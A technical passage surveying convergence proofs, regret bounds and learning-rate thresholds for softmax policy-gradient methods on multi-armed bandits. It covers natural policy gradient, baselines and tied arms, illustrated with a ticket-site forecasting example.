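If the policy ends on arm i, then V tends to r(i). For any arm a better than i, r(a) eventually exceeds V by at least some margin c, and from then on the logit of a rises by at least ηcπ(a) per round on average. These average rises add up to roughly ηcS or more, where S is the sum of arm a's probabilities over the run so far. The variance of the noise in the updates is also proportional to π(a), so the accumulated noise is on the order of η√S, apart from a logarithmic factor. Freedman's inequality makes this noise estimate precise.

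If S grows without bound, it outgrows √S and the better arm's logit goes to infinity. If S stays finite, both totals stay finite and the logit moves only a finite amount. Either way, the logit is bounded below. The same reasoning with the signs reversed shows that the logit of every arm worse than i is bounded above.

With a margin of 0.05 and payoffs between −1 and 1, the constants are so large that S has to reach several million before the inequality guarantees that the rise outweighs the noise. This doesn't affect a statement about the limit.

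What remains is to show that arm i's own logit has a ceiling too. There are two ways the run could go.

If the better arms come up only finitely often, their probabilities have a finite sum over time, by Borel–Cantelli. The worse arms' logits are bounded above and the better arms' logits are bounded below, so the worse arms are never more than a constant factor more probable than the better arms. The worse arms' probabilities therefore also have a finite sum, and so does 1 − π(i). Each time arm i comes up, its logit gains at most ηR(1 − π(i)), so these gains have a finite sum too. This generalizes the two-arm calculation.

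Alternatively, some better arm may be chosen infinitely often. Its logit then goes to infinity, and it becomes far more likely than the worse arms. In the lunch example, let arm i be the middling place, with an average reward of 0.7. The best place yields 0.1 more than that on average, and the bad place 0.4 less. Once the best place is more than four times as likely as the bad one, the policy's average reward V is above 0.7. From then on the middling place yields less than V, so its logit drifts down, and the drift again outweighs the noise.

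So arm i's logit is at most some constant C, and a better arm's logit is at least some constant F. The probability of arm i is then at most exp(C)/(exp(C) + exp(F)), which is less than 1, so the policy can't have ended on arm i.

Sharan Vaswani, Michael Lu and Anant Raj found a mistake at this point in the original proof, and the corrected version fixes it by adding Freedman's inequality. Lattimore mentions another small flaw, found by Baudry and colleagues, but it affects the paper's regret bound, not the result about the final arm.

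### Any constant learning rate

The part of the argument that relies on V fails for large steps, because V can then fall on average. Suppose two arms always give rewards of 1 and 0.8, arm 1 has probability 0.9, and η = 10. Arm 1's probability rises to about 0.985 if arm 1 is drawn and falls to about 0.000005 if arm 2 is drawn. On average, arm 1's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.887, and V falls from 0.98 to 0.977. Yet arm 1's logit rises by 0.18 on average in the same round, in agreement with the formula for the expected update.

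The proof in *Small steps no more* therefore uses the logits and how often each arm is chosen, instead of V. It has four steps.

If the algorithm draws an arm a only finitely often, the arm's logit stays bounded. Each draw of a changes the logit by at most ηR, and there are only finitely many of these changes. Each draw of another arm changes it by at most ηRπ(a). By Borel–Cantelli, the probabilities π(a) have a finite sum over time, so these changes also have a finite total.

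At least two arms are drawn infinitely often. With infinitely many rounds and finitely many arms, at least one arm must be. If only one were, every other arm would have a bounded logit. The lone arm's logit would also be bounded, because each of its gains is at most ηR times the other arms' total probability, and the sum of that probability over all rounds is finite. With every logit bounded, every arm's probability would stay above some positive number, so every arm would be drawn infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The argument holds for any η, since a larger η makes the bounds larger but still finite.

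In the two-arm case, the algorithm samples both arms infinitely often, and the better arm's logit rises on average while the worse arm's falls. These drifts add up to infinity and outgrow the noise, by the comparison of S with √S, so the better arm's logit goes to infinity and the worse arm's to minus infinity.

With three or more arms, the best arm must still be one of those that come up infinitely often. Suppose instead that the employee goes to the best place only finitely often and keeps going to the other two forever. In the long run V then lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the bad place's reward is below average and its logit has a ceiling. The best place's logit is bounded because the employee goes there only finitely often. So there is a fixed number M such that the bad place is never more than M times as likely as the best place. The bad place's probabilities add up to infinity, and the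 best place's probabilities are at least 1/M as large, so they add up to infinity too. The employee would then go back to the best place infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

The last step rules out the worse arms one at a time, starting with the lowest-paying. V eventually stays above the lowest mean payoff among the arms that come up infinitely often, so that arm's logit drifts down to minus infinity. The best arm's logit has a floor, so the lowest arm's probability becomes negligible next to the best arm's. All the arms that pay less than the second-lowest arm are then negligible compared with the best arm, so V eventually stays above the second-lowest arm's payoff too, and its logit also goes to minus infinity. The argument repeats until only the best arm is left, and its probability tends to 1.

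The algorithm samples at least two arms infinitely often in every run, including those that converge. So it never stops trying some worse arm, even though the probability of choosing a worse arm tends to 0.

### A proof that follows the odds

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) gives a shorter proof for small learning rates. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and falls on average in every round.

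With two arms, the odds of the worse arm, h = π(2)/π(1), will do. Over one round the average change in h is at most

−2ηπ(2)²(Δ − ηG),

where Δ is the gap and G is a bound on the average squared payoff, slightly enlarged to allow for rare big payoffs. If η is less than Δ/G, then h falls on average. It can't fall below zero, so all the falls together can't exceed the value it started from. That makes the sum of π(2)² over the whole run finite, with probability 1, and the terms of a finite sum tend to 0. So the worse arm's probability tends to 0, and the proof is complete.

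With more arms, the odds of a single worse arm against the best one can rise on average. In the lunch policy with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the middling place's logit rises by about 0.0029η per round and the best place's by only about 0.0010η, so the middling place's odds against the best place increase. This happens because the bad place lowers V below 0.7. To compensate, Jia and Ouyang add the product of the odds for every group of worse arms, with a larger weight for larger groups. The total then falls on average.

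Their theorem for the ordinary round-by-round algorithm allows a learning rate of up to Δ/(KG), where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. For the ticket site's menu, this allows a learning rate of 0.003, more than 4,000 times the rate used in the 2023 proof. The theorem's assumptions are also weaker. Only the best arm has to be unique, so worse arms may tie. Payoffs may be unbounded as long as very large ones are rare enough, which covers the bell-shaped noise used in many simulations. The payoff distributions may also change from round to round, as long as each arm's mean stays the same.

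When the learning rate η is large, noise can push the odds up on average, so Jia and Ouyang study the odds raised to a small power γ. This shrinks the effect of the drift in proportion to γ and the effect of the noise in proportion to γ², so for any η, the drift outweighs the noise when γ is small enough. They then rule out the worse arms, starting with the worst, much as before. They prove this in an idealised continuous-time model, where rounds are extremely short and the logits follow a continuous random path.

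That second proof is a useful check on *Small steps no more*, which has one step that isn't fully justified. A supporting lemma there compares an arm chosen infinitely often with an arm chosen only finitely often, and shows that the ratio of their probabilities exceeds any given number at some point. The main proof then assumes that the ratio stays large from some round on, which doesn't follow from the lemma as stated. The second proof avoids the lemma by using small powers of the odds. Its estimates also seem to carry over from continuous time to ordinary rounds when payoffs are bounded, though Jia and Ouyang state their round-by-round theorem only for small learning rates. So the 2024 theorem is very probably right, even if a careful reader would want that step written out.

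### What the theorems assume

The number of arms must be finite. With infinitely many, the algorithm could try new arms forever and draw none of them infinitely often, and the second step of the 2024 proof would fail.

Each arm must also have its own logit. In a neural network, making one forecast more likely also changes the probabilities of others through shared parameters. *Small steps no more* leaves that case to future work.

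Both Mei papers assume that payoffs are bounded, because otherwise a single round could move a logit by any amount, and that each arm's mean payoff is constant. They also assume that no two arms have the same mean, although in both papers Mei et al. expect the result to hold without this condition. Lattimore summarises the 2024 theorem as needing only a unique best arm, but the theorem as stated also excludes ties between bad arms.

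The conclusion holds only "almost surely". Exceptions are conceivable, such as a run that draws the same worse arm forever, but together they have probability zero. The result applies to infinitely long runs and doesn't limit how long a run may spend on the wrong arm first, so a finite run may end before the learner settles on the best arm.

In the example with two arms, where arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 would pay 2, the chance that the algorithm draws only arm 1 for T rounds shrinks roughly like T to the power −1/(2η). This chance tends to zero for every η, as the theorem requires. With η = 1, it is about 1 in 2,000 for a million rounds.

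With η = 10 it is about 36%. If arm 1 comes up in the first round, which happens half the time, that one payoff cuts the probability of arm 2 from 0.5 to about 0.00005, and it keeps shrinking from there. Arm 2 will still come up eventually, with probability 1, but there is more than a one-in-three chance that the algorithm won't try it in the next 500 billion rounds.

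## How long does convergence take, and how often do runs get stuck?

Alongside their convergence theorem, Mei and colleagues proved a rate, which bounds how far the policy is from optimal after a finite number of rounds. The shortfall is the best arm's mean payoff minus the policy's mean payoff. With their small constant learning rate, the expected shortfall after t rounds is at most C/t for some constant C, so training for twice as long halves the bound. Summing the shortfall over T rounds gives a regret of at most C log T + 1. No algorithm that performs well on every bandit problem can have regret that grows more slowly than logarithmically in T.

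The trouble is the size of C:

C = 80K^{3/2}R³ / (Δ²E[c²]).

Δ and R mean the same as in their learning rate formula. The new quantity, c, is the lowest probability that the best arm has at any point in a run, and E[c²] is the average of c² over runs. The convergence theorem shows that c is above zero but not by how much, so nobody can work out C in advance.

For the ticket site's menu of six forecasts, C is about 106 million even if the probability of choosing the forecast 1.0 never falls below its starting value of 1/6. The shortfall on this menu can't exceed 0.1, so the bound C/t is uninformative until the site has forecast about a billion concerts.

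Actual runs converge much faster than this. Mei and colleagues simulated ten arms with random mean payoffs, starting from equal probabilities, and averaged ten runs of two million rounds each. The shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/t.

The flaw Baudry and colleagues found affects this regret bound. They repaired the proof for two arms, and Lattimore thinks a corrected proof would probably still give regret that grows like a power of log T. Later work has proved logarithmic bounds in other ways, so the repair matters little now.

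### Two kinds of loss

With two arms, let p be the probability of the better one. Each round then costs Δ(1 − p) on average. Baudry and colleagues split 1 − p into two parts,

1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²,

and add up each part over the run.

The better arm's logit rises on average by ηΔp(1 − p) per round, so the first part of the regret adds up to the average final logit divided by η. The logit is half the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better arm, p/(1 − p). These odds rise on average by at most a fixed amount per round, so after T rounds they are at most roughly proportional to T. This part of the regret is therefore logarithmic in T for every learning rate, and a larger η makes it smaller.

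The second part, (1 − p)², is tiny once p is close to 1. Its total over a run, which Baudry and colleagues call the failure regret, is large only when the better arm stays unlikely for a long time. When η is below about Δ, this total is at most 1/(2η(Δ − η)) on average, however long the run, by the odds argument from the convergence proof.

Together the two parts give

regret ≤ log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η) + Δ/(2η(Δ − η)),

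apart from a small correction to η in the last term. With Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 20,000 rounds, the limit is about 80. Choosing between the arms at random would lose 1,000.

### Why a large learning rate fails

Baudry and colleagues show that when η is above about Δ, regret grows like a power of T on some problems. In their example, the better arm gives a reward of 1 or −1, with a mean of Δ, and the other arm always gives 0. A reward of 0 leaves the logits unchanged, so they move only when the algorithm picks the better arm.

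Suppose that arm's early rewards are mostly −1. Once p is small, each −1 lowers its logit by nearly 2η relative to the other arm's, and each 1 raises it by as much. After about (log T)/(2η) more losses than wins, p is about 1/T, and the arm may well not be chosen again before the run ends.

How likely is that? A gambler who wins each even bet with probability (1 + Δ)/2 has a chance of ((1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ))^m of ever falling m bets behind, which is close to exp(−2Δm) for small Δ. Putting in m = (log T)/(2η) gives a probability of about

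T^(−Δ/η).

Each stuck run has regret of about ΔT, so together these runs add a term of order T^(1 − Δ/η) to the expected regret. For small Δ, this shortcut gives the same exponent as Baudry and colleagues' longer proof. If η is below Δ, the exponent is negative and the stuck runs add little to the expected regret. If η is 2Δ, regret grows at least as fast as the square root of T, and if η is 5Δ, at least as fast as T^(4/5).

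With Δ = 0.1, 20,000 rounds and a learning rate of η = 0.5, the algorithm effectively stops choosing the better arm once that arm has about 11 more losses than wins, which happens in roughly one run in nine. With η = 0.05, it takes about 110 more losses than wins, and the chance is around 3 in 10 billion.

This is consistent with the theorem that every run converges almost surely. Each stuck run eventually recovers, but at any given T some share of the runs has not recovered yet, and that share can shrink too slowly to keep the average regret logarithmic. *Small steps no more* proves that, for any constant learning rate, a run's average shortfall eventually falls like (log T)/T. This rate covers only the rounds after some time τ, from which point the best arm always has at least half the probability, and the proof gives no upper bound on τ.

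The threshold also means that no constant learning rate is safe for every problem, since any η is larger than some gap. A user who knows the run length T but not Δ can set η to √((log T)/T), which is about 0.022 for 20,000 rounds. For two arms, Baudry and colleagues show that the regret is then at most of order √(T log T), whatever the gap.

The threshold rises from about Δ to about Δ/s² if the average squared payoff, and the averages of all higher powers of the payoff, are at most s². Advertising is a natural example, because most adverts get no click and pay nothing.

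### How many runs fail in practice

Baudry and colleagues tested the two-arm results on arms with rewards of 1 or −1 and means of 0.1 and 0. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times at each of four learning rates and counted the runs whose regret exceeded TΔ/2, the expected regret of choosing arms uniformly at random.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
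| Δ/2 = 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Δ = 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ = 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 5Δ = 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

If the share of stuck runs shrinks like T^(−Δ/η), going from 5,000 to 20,000 rounds should multiply it by about 0.06, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.76 for the four learning rates. The table gives 0.09, 0.22, 0.47 and 0.78, which is close enough to use the formula for rough forecasts of longer runs. At η = 5Δ, cutting the share of stuck runs from 15.5% to 1% would take about 18 billion rounds.

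A large η is tempting because successful runs lose less with it. By the formula for the first part of the regret, a successful run of 20,000 rounds loses about 8 with η = 0.5 and about 60 with η = 0.05. But a stuck run can lose nearly 2,000, and someone who tried the larger rate a few times might see only quick successes.

The simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same trade-off with four arms, whose mean payoffs were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. Each learning rate was tested in ten runs of a million rounds. All ten runs converged at η = 1 and at η = 10. At η = 100, one run was still far from the best arm at the end, and at η = 1000, three were. The runs that succeeded at η = 1000 ended with a shortfall of around e^(−200), compared with about e^(−14) at η = 1.

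Those learning rates are much larger than the gap of 0.15, but the payoffs in this experiment were small and had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its threshold is well above Δ. Ten runs are also too few to detect a modest failure rate. If a quarter of runs at η = 10 got stuck, all ten would still succeed more than 5% of the time.

### More arms need a smaller learning rate

The update of the best arm's logit depends on the total probability of the other arms and their average payoff, but not on how many there are. If nine identical bad arms share the remaining probability, their total probability shrinks just as fast as a single bad arm's would, so each gets only a ninth of the exploration.

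Baudry and colleagues turn this into a limit on η by considering an easy problem, in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0 and every other arm always gives −Δ. The gradient bandit's regret on this problem is only about (log T)/η, however many arms there are. A classic lower bound implies that any algorithm that performs well on every problem must try each bad arm often enough to rule it out, so when Δ is small its regret here must be at least about (K − 1)/2 times log T. If η is above about 2/(K − 1), the gradient bandit's regret falls below this minimum, so there must be another problem on which its regret grows like a power of T.

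The limit for six arms is about 0.4, which is much looser than a gap of 0.02 would suggest. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that the true threshold is near 2Δ/K, where Δ is the gap and K is the number of arms. When all the worse arms have the same gap, they prove logarithmic regret for η slightly below 2Δ/(K + 2), which is close to the conjectured threshold.

They also simulated ten arms. The best arm gave a reward of 1 or −1 with a mean of 0.1, the second-best always gave 0, and the other eight always gave −1. The conjectured threshold for η is 0.02. Average regret grew logarithmically at η = 0.01 and 0.02 but not at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. At η = 0.5 the runs split into two groups, with about 30% in the group that failed and very few in between.

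### Two good arms among many bad ones

Lattimore found a harder case. Suppose a town has two excellent lunch places whose averages differ by only 0.02, and dozens of terrible ones. At first the employee is equally likely to choose any of them. The probabilities of the terrible places quickly fall, and the logits of both excellent places rise.

The logits of the two excellent places don't rise together. A logit moves in proportion to its arm's own probability, so whichever place is slightly ahead gains faster and pulls further ahead. The true difference in quality gives the better place a small head start, but a few lucky meals can give the other one a head start instead. In Lattimore's approximation, the difference between the two logits has a mean of 2Δ and a standard deviation of √η, both multiplied by the same growing factor, so the growth magnifies luck as much as quality.

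If √η is much larger than Δ, which place wins is close to a coin toss. With Δ = 0.02, payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, and η = 0.0067, the approximation puts the wrong place ahead in about 31% of runs, compared with about 2% when η = Δ² = 0.0004. By the time the terrible places are negligible, the winner has nearly all the probability. If the winner is the wrong place, the algorithm is left with a two-armed problem and a very bad starting point.

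Lattimore proves that, in the idealised continuous-time model, the expected regret over a run of length n is proportional to nΔ if the number of arms K is at least some multiple of log(n/Δ) and η lies between a multiple of Δ² and a multiple of 1/K. The algorithm then loses a fixed share of what it would lose by always choosing the second-best arm. Simulations of the ordinary round-by-round algorithm with Δ = 0.002 show the same behaviour. It doesn't appear with only three arms, where Lattimore believes the lower bound fails.

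The upper bounds in Lattimore's two papers need a learning rate of about this size. For the round-by-round algorithm with payoffs between 0 and 1, Lattimore proves a regret of order K log K log n/η if

η ≤ Δ² / (120 Δmax log(nK)),

where Δ is the gap to the next best arm and Δmax is the gap to the worst. Several arms may tie for best.

The squared gap comes from the rich-get-richer effect. The best arm's logit rises on average relative to a worse arm's as long as it has not fallen behind by more than about Δ/(2Δmax). Over a run, bad luck can set it back by roughly η log(n)/Δ, up to a constant, which stays within that limit only if η is below a multiple of Δ²/(Δmax log n). If all the worse arms are equally bad, then Δmax = Δ and the condition becomes linear in the gap.

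### Which threshold is right?

Jia and Ouyang proved in July 2026 that, in a continuous-time model with payoff noise of variance 1, regret is logarithmic for every η below the conjectured threshold of 2Δ/K. This holds even though Lattimore's hard case, which uses the same model, seems to refute that threshold because Δ² can be far smaller than 2Δ/K.

Both results can hold because Jia and Ouyang's bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms, K. In Lattimore's case, K is large compared with log n, so this constant can exceed the largest possible regret over n rounds. The conjectured threshold therefore seems right for fixed K and a long enough run, but the required length may grow exponentially with K. For shorter runs with many bad arms, the safe learning rate is closer to Δ².

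The limit of 2/(K − 1) is similarly restricted, since Baudry and colleagues' result concerns a fixed η in ever longer runs. Lattimore's condition doesn't shrink in proportion to 1/K, but this is consistent with the limit because Lattimore's η gets smaller as the planned run gets longer.

A small learning rate matters mostly early on, when chance can still make the learner settle on the wrong arm. Lattimore and *Small steps no more* therefore both suggest increasing η over the run. Neither tests a schedule. Choosing one is difficult because the point at which a larger η becomes safe depends on which arm is best, and the learner doesn't know that.

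### Starting from the wrong policy

Every run so far has started with equal probabilities. A forecaster already trained on past concerts might instead start with nearly all its probability on a moderate forecast such as 0.6 and very little on 1.0.

Mei and colleagues show that a bad start can lead to a long plateau, during which the policy mostly picks a worse arm and hardly changes. They construct a problem in which the expected shortfall stays above 0.9Δ for a number of rounds proportional to 1/(Δπ₀), where π₀ is the best arm's starting probability. They also simulated ten arms with η = 0.01, starting the best arm's probability at 0.03 and at 0.02. The probability went to 1, but only after a long plateau.

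The length of a plateau is easy to work out for two arms if every update follows the exact gradient. The better arm's probability p then rises by

2ηΔp²(1 − p)²

per round. One factor of p is there because the arm comes up only that often, and the other because a change in the logit has little effect on a probability that is already tiny. While p is small, this means that 1/p falls by about 2ηΔ per round. It starts at 1/π₀, so the plateau lasts about

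1/(2ηΔπ₀) rounds.

At the ticket site, Δ = 0.04 for the forecasts 0.6 and 1.0. With η = 0.01 and a starting probability of 0.0001 for 1.0, the plateau lasts about 12.5 million forecasts. If the two start with equal probabilities, with the same η, the probability of choosing 1.0 reaches 0.9 after about 17,000 forecasts.

Halfway through the plateau, after more than 6 million forecasts, the probability of forecasting 1.0 is only 0.0002. It reaches 0.001 after nine tenths of the plateau, and then 1.0 fairly suddenly becomes the dominant forecast.

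The site publishes 1.0 about 13,000 times during those 12.5 million forecasts. If it learned from real payoffs instead of exact gradients, chance in those rounds would shift the difference between the logits by around 2 in either direction, so the plateau could easily be several times shorter or longer.

The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. At η = 0.04, which is about the two-arm threshold, the plateau would still last around 3 million forecasts, and a much higher rate brings back the risk of getting stuck through bad luck.

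Adding 0.8 as an intermediate option doesn't necessarily help. If the policy concentrates on 0.8 first, its mean payoff rises to 0.78. The advantage of 1.0 over the policy is then 0.02 instead of 0.04, so the logit of 1.0 grows half as fast at the same probability.

### Learning rates for the ticket site

The full menu has six forecasts, with mean payoffs rising from 0.70 to 0.80 in steps of 0.02. The results above allow very different learning rates for this menu. The last column of the table shows how many concerts it would take, following the exact gradient, for the probability of the forecast 1.0 to rise from 1/6 to 1/2.

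| Result | Condition on η | Largest η for this menu | Concerts to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, proved | Δ²/(40K^{3/2}) | 0.0000007 | 200 million |
| Lattimore, proved, for a run of a million rounds | Δ²/(120 Δmax log(nK)) | 0.000002 | 64 million |
| Jia and Ouyang, proved | ηK·exp(ηK) ≤ Δ | 0.003 | 45,000 |
| Baudry and colleagues, conjectured | 2Δ/K | 0.0067 | 21,000 |

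The largest and smallest rates differ by a factor of about 10,000. At Lattimore's rate, a million concerts would raise the probability of 1.0 only from 16.7% to about 17.0%. Bad luck would not get the run stuck, because the run would hardly learn anything. Even at the conjectured threshold, a hall with one concert a week would need about 400 years, so the site would have to pool results from thousands of similar halls.

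Jia and Ouyang's rate is fast enough to be useful, but their guarantee for it is weak. The exponential constant in their regret bound is about 140 million for this menu. Always publishing the worst forecast loses only 0.1 per concert, so the bound tells us nothing until after more than a billion concerts. The simulations suggest that typical regret is far lower, but nobody has proved this for a menu like this one.

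A finer menu makes these conditions harder to meet. If the site can publish any whole percentage, the best two forecasts are 1.00 and 0.99, with mean payoffs only 0.001 apart, and the conjectured threshold falls to about 0.00002. But ending on 0.99 instead of 1.00 lowers the mean payoff by only that 0.001 per concert, and a forecast of 99% influences ticket sales almost as much as one of 100%, so a learner that gets stuck on a neighbour of the best forecast has still learned to exaggerate.

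Slower learning is a more serious problem. Each of the 101 forecasts starts with about 1% of the probability, and a logit moves in proportion to its arm's probability. At the same learning rate, the policy's mean payoff initially improves more than 20 times more slowly than with the menu of six, so the policy takes far longer to get near the best forecast.

Weak influence slows learning even more. With two equally likely arms and η equal to the gap Δ between their mean payoffs, the better arm needs about 6.6/Δ² rounds to reach a probability of 0.9. For the forecasts 0.6 and 1.0 at the ticket site, that is about 4,000 concerts. If a forecast can change the chance of a sell-out only from 30% to 40%, the two forecasts to compare are 0.33, which is almost exactly self-fulfilling, and 0.31, which is close to influence-optimal. Their mean payoffs differ by about 0.00024, so learning takes around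 115 million concerts by the same formula. Halving a weak influence cuts this difference to about a quarter, which makes learning take about 16 times as long.

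## Which changes to the algorithm or the payoffs remove the guarantee?

Plateaus occur because the softmax update takes tiny steps once one arm is nearly certain. Enlarging those steps can speed up learning, but it can also remove the guarantee.

### A faster update that can commit forever

Natural policy gradient divides the payoff by the probability of the chosen arm. If the algorithm picks arm a and receives payoff R, then

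θ(a) rises by ηR/π(a),

and the other logits stay where they are. Arm a comes up with probability π(a), so the division cancels on average, and its logit rises by ηr(a) per round however rare the arm is.

Suppose one arm always pays 1, the other always pays 1.2, and η = 1. If the learner could take the average step exactly, the odds of choosing the better arm would grow by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, every round. Even from a starting probability of 0.0001, the better arm would become as likely to be chosen as the worse one after about 46 rounds.

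With sampled payoffs, the same rule can go badly wrong. Let the two arms start with equal probabilities. Half the time the worse arm comes up first, and its logit jumps by 1/0.5 = 2, which takes its probability to 0.881. A second pick adds 1/0.881, or about 1.14, and the probability becomes 0.958. After two more picks it is 0.994. The chance that the algorithm never tries the better arm is the product of these probabilities:

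0.5 × 0.881 × 0.958 × 0.985 × 0.994 × ... ≈ 0.41.

Each pick of the worse arm adds at least 1 to its logit, so the better arm's probability shrinks exponentially, and the later factors are so close to 1 that the product stays well above zero. The better arm's payoff does not appear in the calculation, so even if it were 100, 41% of runs would still never pick that arm. Under the plain softmax update, the share of runs that have never picked it keeps falling towards zero.

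A smaller learning rate makes this failure rarer but doesn't rule it out. With η = 0.1, the chance of never trying the better arm is about 1 in 430. In other runs, the algorithm can try the better arm a few times and still commit to the worse one.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner choosing between two arms that pay 1 and 0 can settle on the worse one if it subtracts a negative baseline, which in effect adds a constant to every payoff. In simulations with a baseline of −1, 5% of runs settled on the worse arm at the smallest of three learning rates, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Each rate had 100 runs of 200 rounds.

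Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any number of arms with positive payoffs, and introduced the committal rate, which measures how aggressive an update is. An update has a committal rate of α for an arm if the total probability of the other arms would shrink like 1/t^α when the algorithm picked that arm forever. They proved that an algorithm can converge to the best arm almost surely only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The plain softmax update has a rate of exactly 1, the highest this condition permits. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, so it violates the condition.

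A low committal rate isn't enough, since an algorithm that never changes its logits has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. But the condition does limit speed. If an algorithm treats the best arm and some worse arm alike, and doesn't make the best arm less likely when it picks it, then it can't converge faster than 1/t if it converges to the best arm almost surely. The proofs assume that each arm always gives the same payoff, so the difficulty comes from learning only about the arm one picks, not from noisy payoffs.

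Mei and colleagues use this to explain why practical methods related to natural policy gradient, such as the widely used PPO, often succeed with one random seed and fail with another. They propose running several copies and keeping the best. In the two-arm example, at least 44% of runs pick the better arm every time, so the chance that ten independent runs all fail is below 0.3%. A ticket site would have to run each copy on a separate set of concerts.

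### How a baseline can restore it

A baseline doesn't change the average step, but it can determine whether natural policy gradient converges. If the baseline is the policy's current mean payoff V, then V = 1.1 in the example above when the arms have equal probabilities. Drawing the worse arm changes its logit by (1 − 1.1)/0.5 = −0.2, and drawing the better arm raises its logit by 0.2, so the odds shift toward the better arm in both cases.

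With three or more arms, an arm that is neither best nor worst can still have a payoff above V, so picking it raises its logit. But as its probability approaches 1, V approaches its payoff and the increases shrink toward zero. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that repeated picks then raise the logit only logarithmically, which leaves the other arms a probability of order 1/t, as in the plain softmax update. With this baseline, natural policy gradient converges to the best arm almost surely, and the expected shortfall falls like 1/t.

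Variance reduction, the usual reason for recommending baselines, can't be the explanation here, since the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. Chung and colleagues had already tested the effect of baselines apart from variance, using three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting probability below 1% for the best arm. They compared two baselines with exactly the same variance, one 0.5 above the variance-minimising value and one 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm, while with the lower one some got stuck on the arm with reward 0.7. They also proved that on this bandit the variance-minimising baseline can fail, while any baseline between 0.7 and 1 succeeds with probability 1 despite its larger variance. With a baseline in that range, every arm except the best one loses probability when it is chosen.

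A learner can't simply adopt these remedies, because choosing a baseline between the two best payoffs requires knowing those payoffs. The value baseline requires the true V, and for noisy payoffs the proof also sets each round's learning rate in proportion to π(a)|r(a) − V|. The factor π(a) cancels the division by π(a) that made the method fast. The plateau returned in a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy payoffs, where the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm and stayed near that arm for about 8 million rounds.

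Forced exploration doesn't require this knowledge. Chung and colleagues show that natural policy gradient converges in probability with any bounded baseline if the learner picks arms from a separate distribution, corrects the updates for the difference between that distribution and its policy, and never lets any arm's chance of being picked shrink as fast as 1/√t. At the ticket site, publishing each of the five worse forecasts 1% of the time would lower the average payoff by 0.003 per concert, which is 0.01 times the sum of their gaps.

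### Scores that are always positive

The plain softmax update needs no baseline to converge. Mei and colleagues (2023) showed that a baseline improves only the constants. Their bound on the noise contains the square of the largest possible payoff. A baseline replaces that term with the square of the largest difference between payoff and baseline, which allows a larger learning rate.

The difference can matter for forecasts because the Brier payoff 1 − (p − y)² is never negative. When the ticket site publishes 0.4, its payoff is 0.84 if the concert doesn't sell out and 0.64 if it does. Both payoffs raise the logit of 0.4, even though 0.64 is a poor score on this menu.

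A forecast of 0.5 always pays 0.75, so 0.75 is a natural baseline. Subtracting it makes the payoff measure how much better or worse a forecast did than a forecast of 0.5. The forecast of 0.4 then gains 0.09 or loses 0.11, and the largest average squared payoff on the menu falls from 0.80 to about 0.21. The learning rate that Jia and Ouyang's theorem allows is inversely proportional to this quantity, so it becomes roughly four times larger.

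Subtracting a fixed baseline from the payoffs doesn't affect the convergence theorem, because the result is another bandit with bounded payoffs and the same best arm. For example, writing the score as −(p − y)² instead of 1 − (p − y)² subtracts a baseline of 1. No forecast then earns a positive payoff when published, but the plain update still converges. The baseline matters much more for natural policy gradient, which can commit to a bad arm if every payoff is positive. The 2021 paper shows that if the baseline exceeds the best arm's payoff, the policy never settles, even without noise.

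Sutton and Barto's textbook suggests using a running average of past payoffs as the baseline. In the 2023 simulations that started from a bad policy, this did worse than no baseline. Mei and colleagues explain that the learner mostly picks one worse arm, so the average settles near that arm's payoff. When the learner does pick the best arm, that arm's logit rises in proportion to the small difference between the two payoffs instead of the full payoff.

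That explanation seems incomplete. Without a baseline, the best arm's logit also falls a little each time the algorithm picks the worse arm. On average, the logit changes by the same amount with or without a baseline, so the difference must come from the noise. From a bad start, extra noise may help, since a lucky streak raises the best arm's probability, which speeds up all later learning.

### When two forecasts tie

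If every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p, the six forecasts on the menu form three tied pairs. The forecasts 0 and 1 both earn 1, 0.2 and 0.8 both earn 0.84, and 0.4 and 0.6 both earn 0.76. The theorem in *Small steps no more* assumes no ties.

*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues) later removed the assumption. It also shows that the algorithm tries every arm infinitely often, whereas the earlier proof guaranteed this for only two arms. So the policy still becomes optimal, which here means that all the probability ends up on 0 and 1 combined.

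The speed of convergence is less settled. Jia and Ouyang's regret bound needs a single best arm, and this menu has a tie for best, but Lattimore's bound for the round-by-round algorithm still applies. The next-best arm is 0.16 worse than the tied arms, and for a run of a million concerts Lattimore's bound requires a learning rate below about 0.00006.

An optimal policy can still put its probability on either of the tied forecasts. If the site forecasts 100%, every concert sells out, and if it forecasts 0%, none does, so both forecasts get a perfect score. Optimality therefore doesn't determine which of the two the policy will learn.

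Suppose the menu contains only 0 and 1, and let D be the logit of 1 minus the logit of 0. If π is the probability of publishing 1, doing so raises D by 2η(1 − π), and publishing 0 lowers it by 2ηπ, so the average change is zero. By a standard theorem, a process with zero average change and bounded steps either settles at a finite value or swings arbitrarily far in both directions. D cannot settle, because its steps don't shrink to zero at any finite value. The policy therefore reaches a point where it publishes one forecast almost every time, later does the same with the other, and keeps alternating forever. The swings take longer and longer. With η = 0.1, after a million concerts the less likely forecast typically has a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

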